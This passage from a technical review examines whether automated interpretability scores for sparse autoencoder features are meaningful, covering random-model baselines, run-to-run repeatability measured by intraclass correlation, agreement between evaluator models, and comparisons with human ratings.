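All these controls change the description or the test. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) instead changed the subject model in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, presented at ICLR in 2026. They tested whether descriptions would score any worse if the model had never been trained.

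They trained separate SAEs on several versions of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. These included the normal trained model, the model at the start of its training, and two models with random weights matched in mean and variance to the trained ones. One of those two kept the trained token embeddings (the vectors that represent each token at the input). As a final control, they used the trained model but replaced every input token with fresh random noise, so that the same word had a different input vector each time it appeared. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote and tested descriptions of 100 features per SAE.

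The trained and random versions of a model often get similar scores, but not always. In the largest model, their fuzzing results overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. Detection results were similar. The random versions did relatively worse in the smallest model, and Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that description scores could be used to distinguish a trained one-layer model from a random one.

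This seems to be because random weights scramble a word's vector without erasing it. If the input is a sum of a few word-like directions, multiplying it by a random matrix gives a sum of a few new directions, which an SAE can still find. In one untrained model, a feature fired on the word "papers", and its description was about that word. In another random model, a feature fired on "small", and the explainer described it as adjectives of size or the things they describe, which is too broad but not absurd.

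Heap and colleagues measured this with the entropy of each feature's activation over tokens. Let *p*ₜ be the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token *t*, over its most strongly activating texts. Then

- entropy = −Σₜ *p*ₜ log *p*ₜ.

A feature that fires on one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that divides its activation equally among eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, so features in later layers depended less on a single token. In the random models, entropy stayed low, and features that fired on a wider range of tokens tended to have worse descriptions. Only the trained models had features that fired on many tokens and still had high-scoring descriptions, a difference the average score did not show.

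### Random parts inside the SAE

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model but froze either the SAE's encoder or its decoder at its random starting values. The encoder determines when each feature fires, and the decoder holds the direction that each feature adds to the model's state. In a milder version, they let the decoder directions change but kept each one at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start.

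They tested descriptions of 200 features per SAE on 50 activating and 50 non-activating texts. The mild version scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. It also came close on other common SAE tests, including one that edits facts in the model's output.

This baseline is less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can have a learned component of length 0.6, which leaves a lot of freedom in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B. More importantly, the encoder was trained as usual, and a description test depends on when the feature fires. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the encoder instead, only about 30 percent of features scored above 0.7. The description score responded strongly to random firing patterns but little to random decoder directions, because the test doesn't use those directions.

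FADE's faithfulness score uses the decoder, so it might detect a fault that clarity, responsiveness and purity would miss. This is far from certain, because the editing test also depends on the decoder, and the mild baseline matched the trained SAE on that test (0.73 against 0.72).

### Do these results discredit the scores?

Researchers often use description scores to argue that one SAE is better than another, or that an SAE has found the units a model computes with. On one reading, a score can't support either conclusion if a random model scores similarly. Korznikov and colleagues call their results a criticism of current evaluation, not a verdict on SAEs, and recommend random baselines as a minimum check.

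The other reading is that the scores worked correctly. If a feature of an untrained model fires on "papers", that description fits and should get a high score. The definitions of clarity, responsiveness and purity don't require the model to have learned the concept. Heap and colleagues allow for this reading. They suggest that an SAE may faithfully describe the simple processing that a random network performs, and they do not claim that SAEs on trained models find nothing more.

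The second reading better describes what the scores measure, but the first is a fair objection to how people use them. A random-model baseline is irrelevant to whether "papers" is the right description of one feature, but it is essential when someone offers an average score as evidence that a model has learned interesting concepts. Faithfulness comes closer to testing that claim because an untrained model does not write coherent text, but a high faithfulness score would still show only that steering works.

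Other tests separate trained from random models more clearly. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for concepts in a model's raw dimensions, without an SAE. This search scored 0.76 to 0.84 on three trained models and 0.60 to 0.68 on versions with random weights, where 0.5 is chance. For image models, *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compared SAE features with human labels. Some of its metrics dropped sharply for an untrained SAE, others hardly changed, and one went up, so each metric evidently has to be tested separately.

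Another possible sign of learned structure is whether a feature reappears when the SAE is retrained from a different random start. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 and counted a feature as recurring if another SAE had a feature whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. Features that recurred in nearly every SAE had higher detection scores than those that recurred in almost none, and removing them harmed the model's predictions much more. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9 percent of the descriptions of unstable features and 11.3 percent of the descriptions of stable ones. A fragment of a word is easy to describe correctly, so a feature can have a good description even if another training run would not find it.

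Random baselines can also change how researchers interpret a real result. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) used SAE features to detect whether a model had undergone supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on example answers. Measured against the variation between training runs, the effect was 15.9 standard deviations with the trained SAE and 16.4 with random directions in its place. The detection was real, but the trained features had contributed nothing to it, so the paper does not call it an "SAE signature".

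## Would the same description get the same score again?

A description can beat every baseline in one run and lose to some of them in the next, because each run depends on a random choice of texts and on a language model's judgement. Van der Ben and colleagues reran the pipeline with one choice changed and measured how much the scores changed. They tested simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity, but not clarity, responsiveness or faithfulness.

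### What changed between runs

The features came from SAEs for two models, the small research model Pythia-160M and the Swiss multilingual model Apertus-8B. Each experiment aimed for about 250 features and used texts of 32 tokens, 10,000 per text collection. Gemini Flash was the evaluator throughout and usually the explainer as well. Four experiments each changed one thing:

- the corpus: the Pile, C4, Wikipedia or computer code from GitHub;
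- the draw: five random selections of ten texts from the 100 that activate the feature most strongly;
- the explainer: Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini;
- the wording: the original description or one of three paraphrases.

Changing the corpus, draw or explainer also produces a new description, so only the wording experiment keeps the description's meaning fixed. A fifth experiment compared three SAE architectures.

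### The intraclass correlation

The main measure is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variance in scores that comes from stable differences between features:

- ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features).

The table shows three imaginary cases in which two features, A and B, each get a score in two runs.

| Case | A, run 1 | A, run 2 | B, run 1 | B, run 2 | ICC |
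|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.97 |
| Swapped | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.80 | −1 |
| Nearly equal | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.62 | −1 |

A is clearly better than B in both runs of the stable case, while in the swapped case their order reverses between runs. The average is 0.6 in run 1 and 0.5 in run 2 in both cases, so the averages alone can't distinguish them. A ratio of variances can't be negative, but the usual estimate of it falls below zero when a feature's own scores differ more than the features differ from each other.

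In the last case, no score moves by more than 0.04, but the ICC is −1. A low ICC can therefore mean either that scores are erratic or that the features hardly differ.

### Which scores repeated

Van der Ben and colleagues call an ICC below 0.5 poor and one of at least 0.75 good. Each cell gives the value for Pythia, then Apertus.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
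| Corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Draw | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.010, −0.078 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.650, 0.849 |

Detection was the most stable score overall. Fuzzing did poorly in every experiment. Just paraphrasing the descriptions changed how fuzzing ranked the features, though it was more stable than the other scores across draws. Purity was fairly stable under paraphrasing, but a feature's purity in one draw barely predicted its purity in another.

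The ten features with the highest purity also changed almost completely between draws. Lists from different draws shared about one feature in ten, which is 1.7 times the overlap expected from random lists on Pythia and 2.2 times on Apertus. After paraphrasing, about nine of the ten features stayed on the list for Pythia and seven or eight for Apertus.

In the researchers' breakdown, the draw accounted for 67 percent of purity's variance on Pythia and 62 percent on Apertus (the appendix gives 63 and 62). SAE architecture accounted for about 1 percent or less. These shares add up to 100 percent but exclude stable differences between features, so they show only how the sources of disturbance compare with each other.

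One Pythia feature comes close to a repeat test, because its printed description was the same in three of the five draws: "Algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions". In those draws, its purity was 0.40, 0.79 and 0.42, and its simulation score ranged from −0.01 to 0.73, while its detection score was 0.65 each time.

Van der Ben and colleagues also tested whether similarly worded descriptions get similar scores, and found that descriptions stayed similar by an automatic measure even when their scores varied. But that measure is weak, since it gave a similarity of 0.81 to one feature's descriptions, which ranged from titles and headings to the passive voice and assembly code.

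### An unexplained shift between draws

According to the paper, average scores stay stable in most conditions while the scores of individual features change. This is true across corpora, where Pythia's average purity was always between 0.62 and 0.63, but not for purity across draws.

| Average purity | Draw 0 | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 | Draw 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
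| Apertus | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.28 |

The averages over the 239 Pythia features differ by up to 0.32 between draws, although random variation in individual features should leave an error of only about 0.01 in each average. The averages also rise and fall together in two unrelated models. Simulation averages show the same pattern, and in the last draw they are negative for both models. Something common to all features must have changed from draw to draw, possibly a shared random seed that fixes the ranks or the order of the texts for every feature.

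The ICC for draws counts such a shift as instability. Removing the shift, using the published averages and standard deviations, raises the ICC for purity to only about 0.12 on Pythia and 0.01 on Apertus, so the order of the features did change between draws. However, the size of the draw effect may be specific to this pipeline.

### Small tests and rare features

The tests were also very small. Detection used ten activating texts and ten others, so each answer changed the score by 0.05. If the evaluator accepted one in five activating texts and none of the others, the average score would be 0.6, with a standard deviation of about 0.06 from chance alone. The observed averages across draws were 0.60 to 0.63, with standard deviations of 0.05 to 0.06. The features' scores hardly varied more than they would by chance, as in the "nearly equal" case above, so a low ICC was almost inevitable.

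Purity seems to have depended on just as few texts. Three of the example features, spread across both models, have the same purity, 0.639. A feature gets this score when only three texts show the concept and they rank second, third and fourth: (1/2 + 2/3 + 3/4) / 3. With so few concept texts, changing one rating can change the score a lot. FADE's larger samples should make its purity scores steadier, though we can't tell from this study by how much.

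Many features also fired too rarely for the test. In the corpus experiment, only 143 of 258 Pythia features fired on at least ten of the 10,000 Pile texts. Unless the pool in the draw experiment was much smaller than 100 texts, the "strongest" texts for similarly rare features would mostly be ones on which the feature didn't fire.

Short texts are less of a concern for FADE, which also uses short sentences, but cutting documents to 32 tokens probably kept only their openings. This may be why, on the Pile, the explainer described both Apertus features in the corpus examples as titles or headings.

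All the paraphrases of a description were scored on the same test texts, so a feature that got easy texts by chance got them every time. A high ICC, such as 0.85, therefore shows that the wording mattered little on those texts, but not that the score would recur on others. Gemini Flash wrote the paraphrases and was also the evaluator. When GPT-4o mini wrote them instead, the ICC for purity on Pythia fell from 0.65 to 0.46.

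As noted earlier, some of the disagreement between corpora may be real, because a feature can be specialised in one domain.

### Does the pipeline matter more than the SAE?

Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that pipeline choices affect all four scores more than SAE architecture does. Their evidence is strong for the scores of individual features. But researchers usually compare architectures by their average scores, because the features of two SAEs don't correspond one to one. Averaging largely cancels out random errors in individual scores.

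| Range of averages on Pythia | Simulation | Purity |
|---|---|---|
| Three architectures | 0.60–0.76 | 0.61–0.63 |
| Four corpora | 0.57–0.71 | 0.62–0.63 |
| Two explainers | 0.74–0.75 | 0.62 |
| Five draws | −0.12–0.52 | 0.30–0.62 |

Changing the architecture moved these averages at least as much as changing the corpus or the explainer did. Only changing the draw moved them much more, and the unexplained shift occurred in that comparison. When two papers use different pipelines, it is safer not to attribute a small difference in average score to their SAEs. A comparison within one paper, with the same texts and several draws, is more reliable.

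### Evidence from other repeats

Chen found much better agreement for simulation. With Jev as evaluator and fixed descriptions of 49 GPT-2 features, scores from two halves of the same test texts had a reliability of 0.925 on one set of texts and 0.888 on another. When Jev scored identical inputs again, fewer than a tenth of its token-level values matched exactly, but the two sets of values correlated at 0.995 or more, so the evaluator's randomness was a minor problem here. Scores for individual features can therefore be repeatable when the description stays the same, which makes the near-zero ICCs look less like a general property of simulation.

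Choosing between rival descriptions of one feature was harder. Chen scored 105 descriptions of the same 49 features, about two for each. For 25 to 31 percent of features, the highest-scoring description differed between the two halves of a text set. Guessing would make it differ about half the time. A pipeline that writes several candidates and keeps the highest-scoring one will therefore often keep a different one if the scoring is repeated.

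*SharedSAE* found that clarity and responsiveness scores correlated highly between models sharing the same features and descriptions, which is the closest thing to a repeat measurement for these two scores. Random error can't have been large in those scores, unless the same generated texts and ratings were used for all the models.

The table shows approximate 95 percent margins of error for a single feature, assuming independent texts and a fixed description. These margins are a lower limit because they include only sampling error.

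| Score | Size of the test | Margin | Margin with four times the texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity of 0.5 | 15 generated texts | ±0.25 | ±0.13 |
| Responsiveness of 0.8 | 15 concept texts, 480 others | ±0.21 | ±0.10 |
| Faithfulness of 0.18 | 50 continuations per factor | ±0.12 | ±0.06 |

The clarity row is for an SAE feature that fires on half of the generated texts and almost no ordinary ones. FADE's samples are probably larger than 15, but texts that the evaluator writes in one reply may resemble each other and so provide less information than the same number of independent texts.

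These margins matter most near FADE's threshold of 0.5 for the faithfulness test. A feature whose true clarity is 0.5 will pass in about half of all runs, so whether it gets a faithfulness score is a matter of chance.

### A different evaluator

Van der Ben and colleagues used one evaluator throughout, so their results don't include variation between evaluators. Puri and colleagues compared other models' ratings with GPT-4o's, and the table gives the full results. Each figure is the share of GPT-4o's ratings that the model matched.

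| Evaluator | Concept absent | Partly present | Clearly present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 63.8% | 22.1% | 20.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77.4% | 9.9% | 70.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.0% | 14.6% | 85.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 88.7% | 31.5% | 92.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 93.4% | 44.8% | 79.3% |

The paper concludes that models smaller than Llama 3.1 8B are probably inadequate for the best results. Of the two best alternatives to GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini misses a fifth of the clear matches. The 70-billion-parameter Llama finds most of them, but it gives a higher rating to more of the texts that GPT-4o rates as unrelated.

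Even 93.4 percent agreement on unrelated texts leaves many disagreements, because unrelated texts are so common. GPT-4o rated 243,233 texts as unrelated and 19,716 as clear matches. GPT-4o mini disagreed on 6.6 percent of the unrelated texts, or about 16,000. FADE discards those that GPT-4o mini rated as partial matches. But if GPT-4o mini rated just 2 percent of the unrelated texts as clear matches, they would make up nearly a quarter of its concept texts, counting only these and the clear matches on which the two models agree.

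The table compares ratings, not the scores calculated from them, and it doesn't show how often GPT-4o would give the same rating twice. Clarity may depend even more on the evaluator, because a new evaluator writes different test texts.

More recent models still give different scores to the same descriptions. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) built an agent that describes an SAE feature's inputs, its effects and the connection between them. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored the descriptions of 250 Gemma Scope features. GPT-5.6-Sol then scored the descriptions eligible for a second judgement, using the same evidence and rules but without seeing the earlier scores.

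| Agreement between the two evaluators | Description of the effects | Description of the connection |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation | 0.811 | 0.649 |
| Same pass or fail decision | 87.1% | 80.4% |

These are not FADE scores, though the effects score is meant to measure something similar to faithfulness. It checks whether a description covers the tokens that steering promotes without also covering those it suppresses. Scoring the connection requires a broader judgement on a scale from 1 to 5, which may explain the lower agreement.

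The high pass rates make the evaluators' agreement look somewhat better than it is. The agent had revised its descriptions using DeepSeek's scores, and 80 percent of features passed all of DeepSeek's criteria. Two evaluators that each passed 80 percent of descriptions at random would agree 68 percent of the time. But the revisions also left fewer bad descriptions in the sample, which tends to lower the rank correlations.

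### How much repetition helps

Van der Ben and colleagues propose checking that scores are stable before using them to compare SAEs. Researchers repeat the evaluation with one factor changed, preferably the draw, and calculate the ICC and the overlap of the top features. Scores pass if the ICC is at least 0.5 and the overlap is at least twice that expected by chance.

The overlap threshold is lenient. With 250 features, two random top-ten lists share 0.4 features on average, so lists that share an average of 0.8 would pass. Anyone who plans to study or steer the top ten features needs a much higher standard.

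They also ask papers to report:

- the corpus, its size and its subject matter;
- how many activating texts they used and how they chose them;
- the number of independent draws;
- the explainer's name and version;
- at least one measure of stability.

The list should also include the evaluator's name, version and prompt, and the number of test texts, since all of these can change a score.

Averaging several draws makes the scores of individual features more reliable. If one draw has an intraclass correlation of ICC, the average of *m* draws has a reliability of

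- *m* · ICC / (1 + (*m* − 1) · ICC).

Detection on Pythia had an ICC of 0.18, so five draws would give a reliability of about 0.52, and reaching 0.75 would take 14 draws. On Apertus, reaching 0.75 would take 40. When the ICC is zero, as it was for purity in this study, more draws would not help because there is no stable difference to recover. Larger tests would be a better use of the budget in that case.

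When comparing averages, scoring more features reduces only the errors that differ from feature to feature. Scoring 10,000 Pythia features instead of 239 would not have removed the shift in purity between draws, because the shift affected all the features. Only more draws, or finding the cause, could do that. The check is practical at this scale, since the five-draw experiment on Pythia took about 6,000 language-model calls and six hours.

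## When do automated scores and human judgement disagree?

Even a perfectly repeatable score can be wrong, so researchers also compare automated scores with people's judgements. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, treat human evaluation as the gold standard and trust a language model's judgement only as far as it agrees with people's.

People are the best authority on whether a sentence fits the phrase "days of the week", because they are the ones who read descriptions. But whether that phrase is the right description of a feature depends on the feature's activations, which a person can misread as easily as a model can.

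### What raters see

Human studies have usually shown raters the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly and asked how well the description matches them. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, point out that this measures only description recall, and only for strong activations. For the hypothetical pets neuron, raters would see two dogs and a cat and approve the description "animal". They would never see the bear, monkey or flamingo, which don't activate the neuron.

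Oikarinen and colleagues gave raters a simpler task. Each rater read a description and picked out which of 15 images showed the concept, without seeing any activations. FADE's evaluator does almost the same task, also rating 15 texts at a time. The researchers then estimated the Pearson correlation between the raters' answers and the neuron's activations across a dataset of 50,000 photographs. They studied image classifiers, but the difficulties they ran into also affect text.

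### Why a small error rate ruins scores for rare concepts

To measure how often raters are wrong, Oikarinen and colleagues chose five neurons with clear concepts, such as "lizard". They had nine workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, label each image. About 13 percent of the answers were wrong.

That may sound tolerable, but suppose a concept appears in 50 of the 50,000 photographs. Raters who are wrong 13 percent of the time will miss six or seven of the 50 and wrongly mark about 6,500 of the others. Fewer than one in a hundred of their positive labels will be right. If *p* is the share of images that show the concept, η the error rate and *q* the share that raters mark, then a neuron that fires exactly when the concept is present gets

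- correlation = (1 − 2η) · √(*p*(1 − *p*) / (*q*(1 − *q*))).

With *p* = 0.001 and η = 0.13, the correlation is 0.07, although the description is perfect and should get 1.

Adding raters only partly solves the problem. If errors are independent, a majority vote of three raters is wrong 4.6 percent of the time, which leaves about 2,300 false labels. With nine raters the error rate falls to 0.3 percent, but the roughly 150 false labels still outnumber the true ones by three to one. Language models have the same problem when they rate rare concepts, as GPT-4o mini's mistakes on unrelated texts showed.

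Oikarinen and colleagues therefore combine the ratings with a prior, an estimate of how likely the concept was before anyone rated the image. With *y* raters answering yes and *n* answering no,

- probability = prior · 0.87ʸ · 0.13ⁿ / (prior · 0.87ʸ · 0.13ⁿ + (1 − prior) · 0.13ʸ · 0.87ⁿ).

If two raters say yes, a prior of 1 percent rises only to 31 percent, while a prior of 50 percent rises to 98 percent. One yes and one no leave the prior unchanged. The researchers took the prior for each image from SigLIP, a model that estimates how well an image matches a phrase.

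Oikarinen and colleagues also used SigLIP to choose the images. Labelling all 50,000 photographs for one description would cost about $600 with three raters, and most of that money would go on images that don't show the concept and barely activate the neuron. They instead drew images more often if the neuron's activation and SigLIP's estimate were both far from their averages, then weighted each image to offset its higher or lower chance of being drawn. This method is called importance sampling. (FADE also oversamples strong activations, but it does not reweight them.) Importance sampling needed about 30 times fewer labels for the same accuracy, and the prior reduced the number by roughly another factor of five. The final study used 90 images and two raters per image, at $0.72 per description.

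### What the corrected human study found

The study covered 1,000 descriptions, from five methods applied to 200 neurons in two image classifiers. Linear Explanations, which fits its descriptions to the whole activation range, had the highest average correlation, at 0.19. CLIP-Dissect, an older method, reached 0.16. Neither uses a language model to write its descriptions. The other three methods were all close to 0.12, including two that do. Oikarinen and colleagues suspect that the language-model methods rely too heavily on the strongest activations and so produce descriptions that are too specific.

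An automated version of the test, with SigLIP in place of the raters, ranked the methods in nearly the same order. The researchers take this as evidence that the automated version is reliable, but the two tests are not independent. SigLIP also selected the images for the human test and supplied the prior, and the winning method had learned its descriptions from SigLIP's labels.

Linear Explanations still came first on both classifiers when every image had the same 1 percent prior, which reduces SigLIP's influence. But its lead over the next method was only 0.02 to 0.03, and each average had a standard error of 0.01 to 0.02. On one classifier, a language-model method moved from third place to second. The human results therefore broadly support the automated ranking but provide little evidence about small differences.

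### People's ratings of language-model features

OpenAI paid contractors to write and evaluate descriptions for its 2023 study of GPT-2 neurons. GPT-4's descriptions were worse than human-written ones. Atkinson and Feucht write that, by human evaluation, larger models simulated activations better but had not reached human performance.

The gap between language models and people in writing descriptions seems to have closed quickly. In 2024 EleutherAI reported that the two describe SAE features similarly. Paulo and colleagues later gave median scores for descriptions of features from Gemma 2 9B.

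| Who wrote the description | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Random description | 0.51 | 0.51 |

A language model did all the scoring, so the table shows only that the human descriptions were no more useful to a model. People might still find them better or worse.

Two other well-known studies use ratings but provide little evidence about whether automated scores agree with human judgement. Bricken and colleagues had a person score features and neurons without knowing which were which. The features scored much higher, which is evidence about the features but not about whether an automated score agrees with people. Templeton and colleagues used ratings from Claude 3 Opus, so their ratings do not provide a human check.

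Paulo and colleagues compared five automated scores directly with human ratings. People rated how well 81 descriptions matched 700 texts, with at least five texts per description. The scale had four levels: unrelated, vaguely related, incomplete but present, and a description of the activating tokens. The researchers averaged the ratings for each description before comparing them with the automated scores.

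| Automated score | Rank correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.69 |
| Simulation | 0.60 |
| Detection | 0.59 |
| Surprisal | 0.34 |
| Embedding | 0.32 |

Surprisal measures whether reading the description helps a language model predict the activating texts. Embedding uses a small model to turn the description and each text into lists of numbers, then compares them. With only 81 descriptions, the 95 percent margins are more than 0.1 either way, so the order of the top three is uncertain, though their lead over the other two is more convincing.

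The ratings may also favour some scores over others. The top level of the scale concerns tokens that activate the feature, so the raters presumably saw mostly texts on which it fires. If so, they were measuring the description's recall. Half of a detection score depends on rejecting texts on which the feature does not fire, which the raters would not have assessed. A description that is too broad could therefore get high ratings but correctly receive a lower detection score.

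### A comparison without descriptions

Paulo and Belrose removed the description from the test. They consider a feature interpretable if a person can tell activating texts from others, even without putting the pattern into words. In their intruder test, a person or a model sees five short texts. Four activate the feature with similar strength, and the fifth, the intruder, activates other features but not this one. Activating tokens are marked in the four texts, and random tokens are marked in the intruder. The person or model has to pick out the intruder, and random guessing succeeds 20 percent of the time.

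The two researchers served as the human judges for 105 SAE features of a small language model, usually answering 10 to 20 questions per feature. They found the intruder 64 percent of the time, and 78 percent of the time for the strongest activations. Their accuracy was above 80 percent for a third of the features and below 30 percent for a seventh. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.83 with theirs. In an earlier version with the same title (Paulo and Belrose, 2025), human accuracy was 65 percent and the correlation was 0.85, for 56 features.

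Agreement with human judgement depended on the model. Four of the five models tested had a Pearson correlation of at least 0.76 with people's judgements, but Llama 3.1 8B reached only 0.52, and its accuracy of 27 percent was barely above chance.

The two human labellers also agreed with each other (correlation 0.87 on 40 features). This is surprisingly high, because each answered only three to five questions per feature. If they had answered different questions, chance alone would probably have made the correlation much lower. They may have answered the same ones, in which case 0.87 partly reflects questions that were easy or hard for everyone. Claude agreed much better with one labeller (0.86) than with the other (0.69).

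Paulo and Belrose compared their own accuracy with the usual description scores for the same 105 features. Their accuracy had a correlation of 0.77 with fuzzing scores and only 0.48 with detection scores, a gap too large for the sample size to explain. One likely reason is that people and the fuzzing evaluator both saw marked tokens, while the detection evaluator did not. A person can also sometimes spot the intruder because its marks fall on arbitrary words, without knowing what the other four texts have in common.

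A low correlation here doesn't necessarily mean that the detection scores are wrong. People can find a feature's texts coherent even if its description is bad, and in that case a low detection score is correct.

### The four FADE scores lack a human check

Puri and colleagues validated their evaluators by comparing them with GPT-4o, not with people. They manually inspected only 50 features, to explain the low scores of neurons in layer 12. If GPT-4o misjudges certain texts, an evaluator that makes the same mistakes will appear accurate.

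Later work doesn't seem to have filled this gap. Boggust and colleagues came closest with the experiment in which 24 experts wrote phrases from descriptions. This was in effect a human version of clarity, but it compared two kinds of description on 12 features and did not test whether clarity scores predict how well people do the task. Van der Ben and colleagues studied how repeatable purity is, again without human ratings. They write in their appendix that purity does not depend on a language model, although they calculate it from a language model's ratings.

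Detection is the best available guide to how well responsiveness and purity scores would agree with human judgements, because its evaluator also judges whole, unmarked texts. Its correlations with human judgements, 0.59 and 0.48, suggest that agreement would be moderate. This evidence is indirect because the formulas and samples differ. No similar evidence is available for faithfulness, which would require people to rate the steered text.

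An inexpensive direct check would be to have people rate a few hundred of the sentences that FADE's evaluator rates, using the same three levels and without seeing the activations. Recalculating responsiveness and purity from their ratings would show how much the scores depend on the evaluator's interpretation of the description. The raters would need to be careful, because a 13 percent error rate would distort the results for rare concepts.

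### Experts and scores on the same features

Kim and colleagues compared expert judgement with automated scores on a larger scale. Their DECODE system covers 16,384 SAE features from layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B. Each feature has three descriptions from different language models, and each description has a fuzzing, a detection and an embedding score. Three interpretability researchers sorted the features into five categories:

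- well-explained: the descriptions capture what the activating texts share;
- missed syntax: they omit a surface pattern, such as part of a word;
- missed context: they omit a topic, domain or tone;
- noisy activation: the activating texts have no coherent pattern;
- incoherent splitting: two features divide one concept arbitrarily.

Each expert assigned final categories to between 85 and 106 features by hand, and a classifier trained on that expert's labels sorted the rest. For comparison, Kim and colleagues sorted the features by fixed rules. The rules used the similarity between features to find splitting, and the description scores to assign the other categories.

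To see which approach was right, Kim and colleagues built a reference set from the 233 features that at least one expert had labelled by hand. One of the researchers relabelled these features over about eight hours, aided by labels and reasons from Claude Opus 4.8. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the new labels are one person's interpretation and not independent truth. The table shows the share of each category that each approach found.

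| Category in the reference set | Fixed rules | Individual experts, with classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Incoherent splitting | 77% | 23–44% |
| Well-explained | 84% | 55–75% |
| Noisy activation | 10% | 67–87% |

The largest disagreement concerns noisy features. The rules classed 58 percent of them as well-explained. Such a feature may score well if its description is vague but still fits the feature's texts better than random ones. "Formal technical writing" might be enough, even if a person reading the texts can't find anything specific that activates the feature.

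The comparison probably makes the scores look worse than they are. The rules accepted a description if its average score was above 0.35, although chance on each of the three tests is 0.5. A stricter cutoff might have rejected more of the noisy features. The experts were also strict, and their final labels marked 43 to 46 percent of all features as noisy. Labelling that many features noisy will catch most of the truly noisy ones, but also some that are well explained.

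The experts did not agree closely with each other either. On features that two of them had labelled by hand, their Cohen's kappa was between 0.48 and 0.66, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They differed mainly in how strict they were about calling a feature well-explained instead of noisy. After the classifier extended their labels, the number of features with missed syntax was 70 for one expert, 820 for another and 1,187 for the third.

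Kim and colleagues summarise accuracy with macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the five categories, which gives rare categories as much weight as common ones. The experts' hand labels scored 0.60 to 0.65, while the labels the classifier added scored 0.23 to 0.29. The classifier's labels lowered each expert's overall score to 0.37 to 0.41, barely above the 0.36 for the fixed rules. Combining all three experts' labels raised the score to 0.62, mostly because hand labels replaced more of the classifier's.

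One of the three experts ignored the scores, another said they had hardly any influence, and the third consulted them but never changed a judgement because of them.

### Partial matches

Some disagreements arise because people and evaluators treat borderline texts differently. In the study by Paulo and colleagues, a text only vaguely related to the description lowered its average rating, whereas FADE discards partial matches. In the earlier example of a suspension-bridge feature described as "the Golden Gate Bridge", half of the ten strongest texts were about other bridges. If people found those texts vaguely related, the average rating would be (5 · 4 + 5 · 2) / 10 = 3, or "incomplete", while purity could still be 1. The lower rating would reflect a real fault in the description that purity can't detect.

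Yes-or-no ratings, like those of Oikarinen and colleagues, require raters to decide every borderline case. Two careful raters may then disagree because they draw the line in different places, and it would be misleading to count that as rater error.

### Word parts and token patterns

One feature in the DECODE study fires on words that begin with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", but apparently not on "state", which has a separate feature. An evaluator shown unmarked sentences would have to notice three letters in one word of each to recognise the first feature. A description of the sentences' subject matter would miss the pattern.

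Marked tokens make such patterns easier to see. Paulo and Belrose found some evidence of this with an embedding model that compared activating texts with each other. Its scores had a correlation of 0.42 with people's accuracy at first, and 0.78 after further training on texts with marked tokens. They suspect that the original model could not interpret the marks, though the training may also have improved it in other ways.

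People are not reliably better than models at noticing surface patterns. One of the DECODE experts remarked that these were easier to overlook than patterns of meaning. A simple program that counts the letters and word endings shared by the marked tokens could help both people and models.

### Topic and tone

An explainer that focuses on the marked words can leave out their context, and fuzzing hardly penalises this. People may be better at spotting that context. If a feature fires on "fold" only in recipes, a person who reads twenty of its texts together will probably notice that they are all about cooking.

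Kim and colleagues suggest reading the fuzzing and detection scores together. A low fuzzing score with a high detection score suggests that the description captures the context but misses the token. The opposite combination would point to missing context. Such errors seem to be less common than noisy features, since only 11 of the 233 features in the reference set had missed context and 16 had missed syntax. With so few examples, it is also hard to say whether people or scores are better at finding these errors.

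### Unstated language

Descriptions rarely say which language they apply to. Readers may take an English description to cover only English text, while an automated evaluator may apply it to other languages too. If a feature fires only on English plurals, a person may consider "plural nouns" accurate, but an evaluator that also accepts German plurals will lower the description's score because the feature doesn't fire on them. If a feature fires on plurals in several languages, an evaluator that writes only English examples will give the description a high clarity score without testing the other languages.

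The "plural nouns" labels in McCann's corpus could have this problem because they don't name a language, but how often it changes a score is unknown. The effect is probably small on mostly English collections like the Pile and larger for multilingual models. Naming the language in the description would remove the ambiguity.

### Plausible wording

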